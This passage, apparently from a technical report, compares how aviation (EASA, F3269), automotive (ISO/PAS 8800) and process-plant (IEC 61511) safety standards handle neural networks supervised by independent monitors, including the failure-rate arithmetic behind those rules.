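EASA may not accept this division. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency does not allow a lower assurance level for a network merely because the network is part of a larger system. An independent monitor that can take control is a stronger reason for a lower level, but they do not describe an exception for it. By contrast, the American drone standard F3269 exempts a properly monitored network from the usual requirements.

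Manufacturers have little reason to use a network in a critical function unless regulators give credit for the monitor, even where the monitor would provide most of the aircraft's protection. To give that credit, regulators need to be confident that the monitor and network will not fail together. A rule for when to give it could therefore allow networks to be used in more critical functions sooner than guidance for a network at level A would.

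### Cars and process plants

The car industry has gone further in writing AI into its standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance for AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers have to set safety requirements for the trained model, manage its data, build a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the model in service. They must also justify their own targets for a network's dangerous errors, since the document sets no general limit like aviation's 10^-9. Compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore not evidence that a network would meet the aviation bound.

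Chemical plants and refineries use IEC 61511. Fink and colleagues observed that it does not address neural networks in safety functions. The standard separates the system that runs the plant from the safety system that shuts it down, so engineers can put a network in the control system without relying on it for safety. They may not claim that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record.

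The safety system has to provide the rest of the protection, and the calculation is the same as for an aircraft with a monitored network. To reach 10^-9 per hour, the safety system must miss no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000, and its failures must be independent of the control system's.
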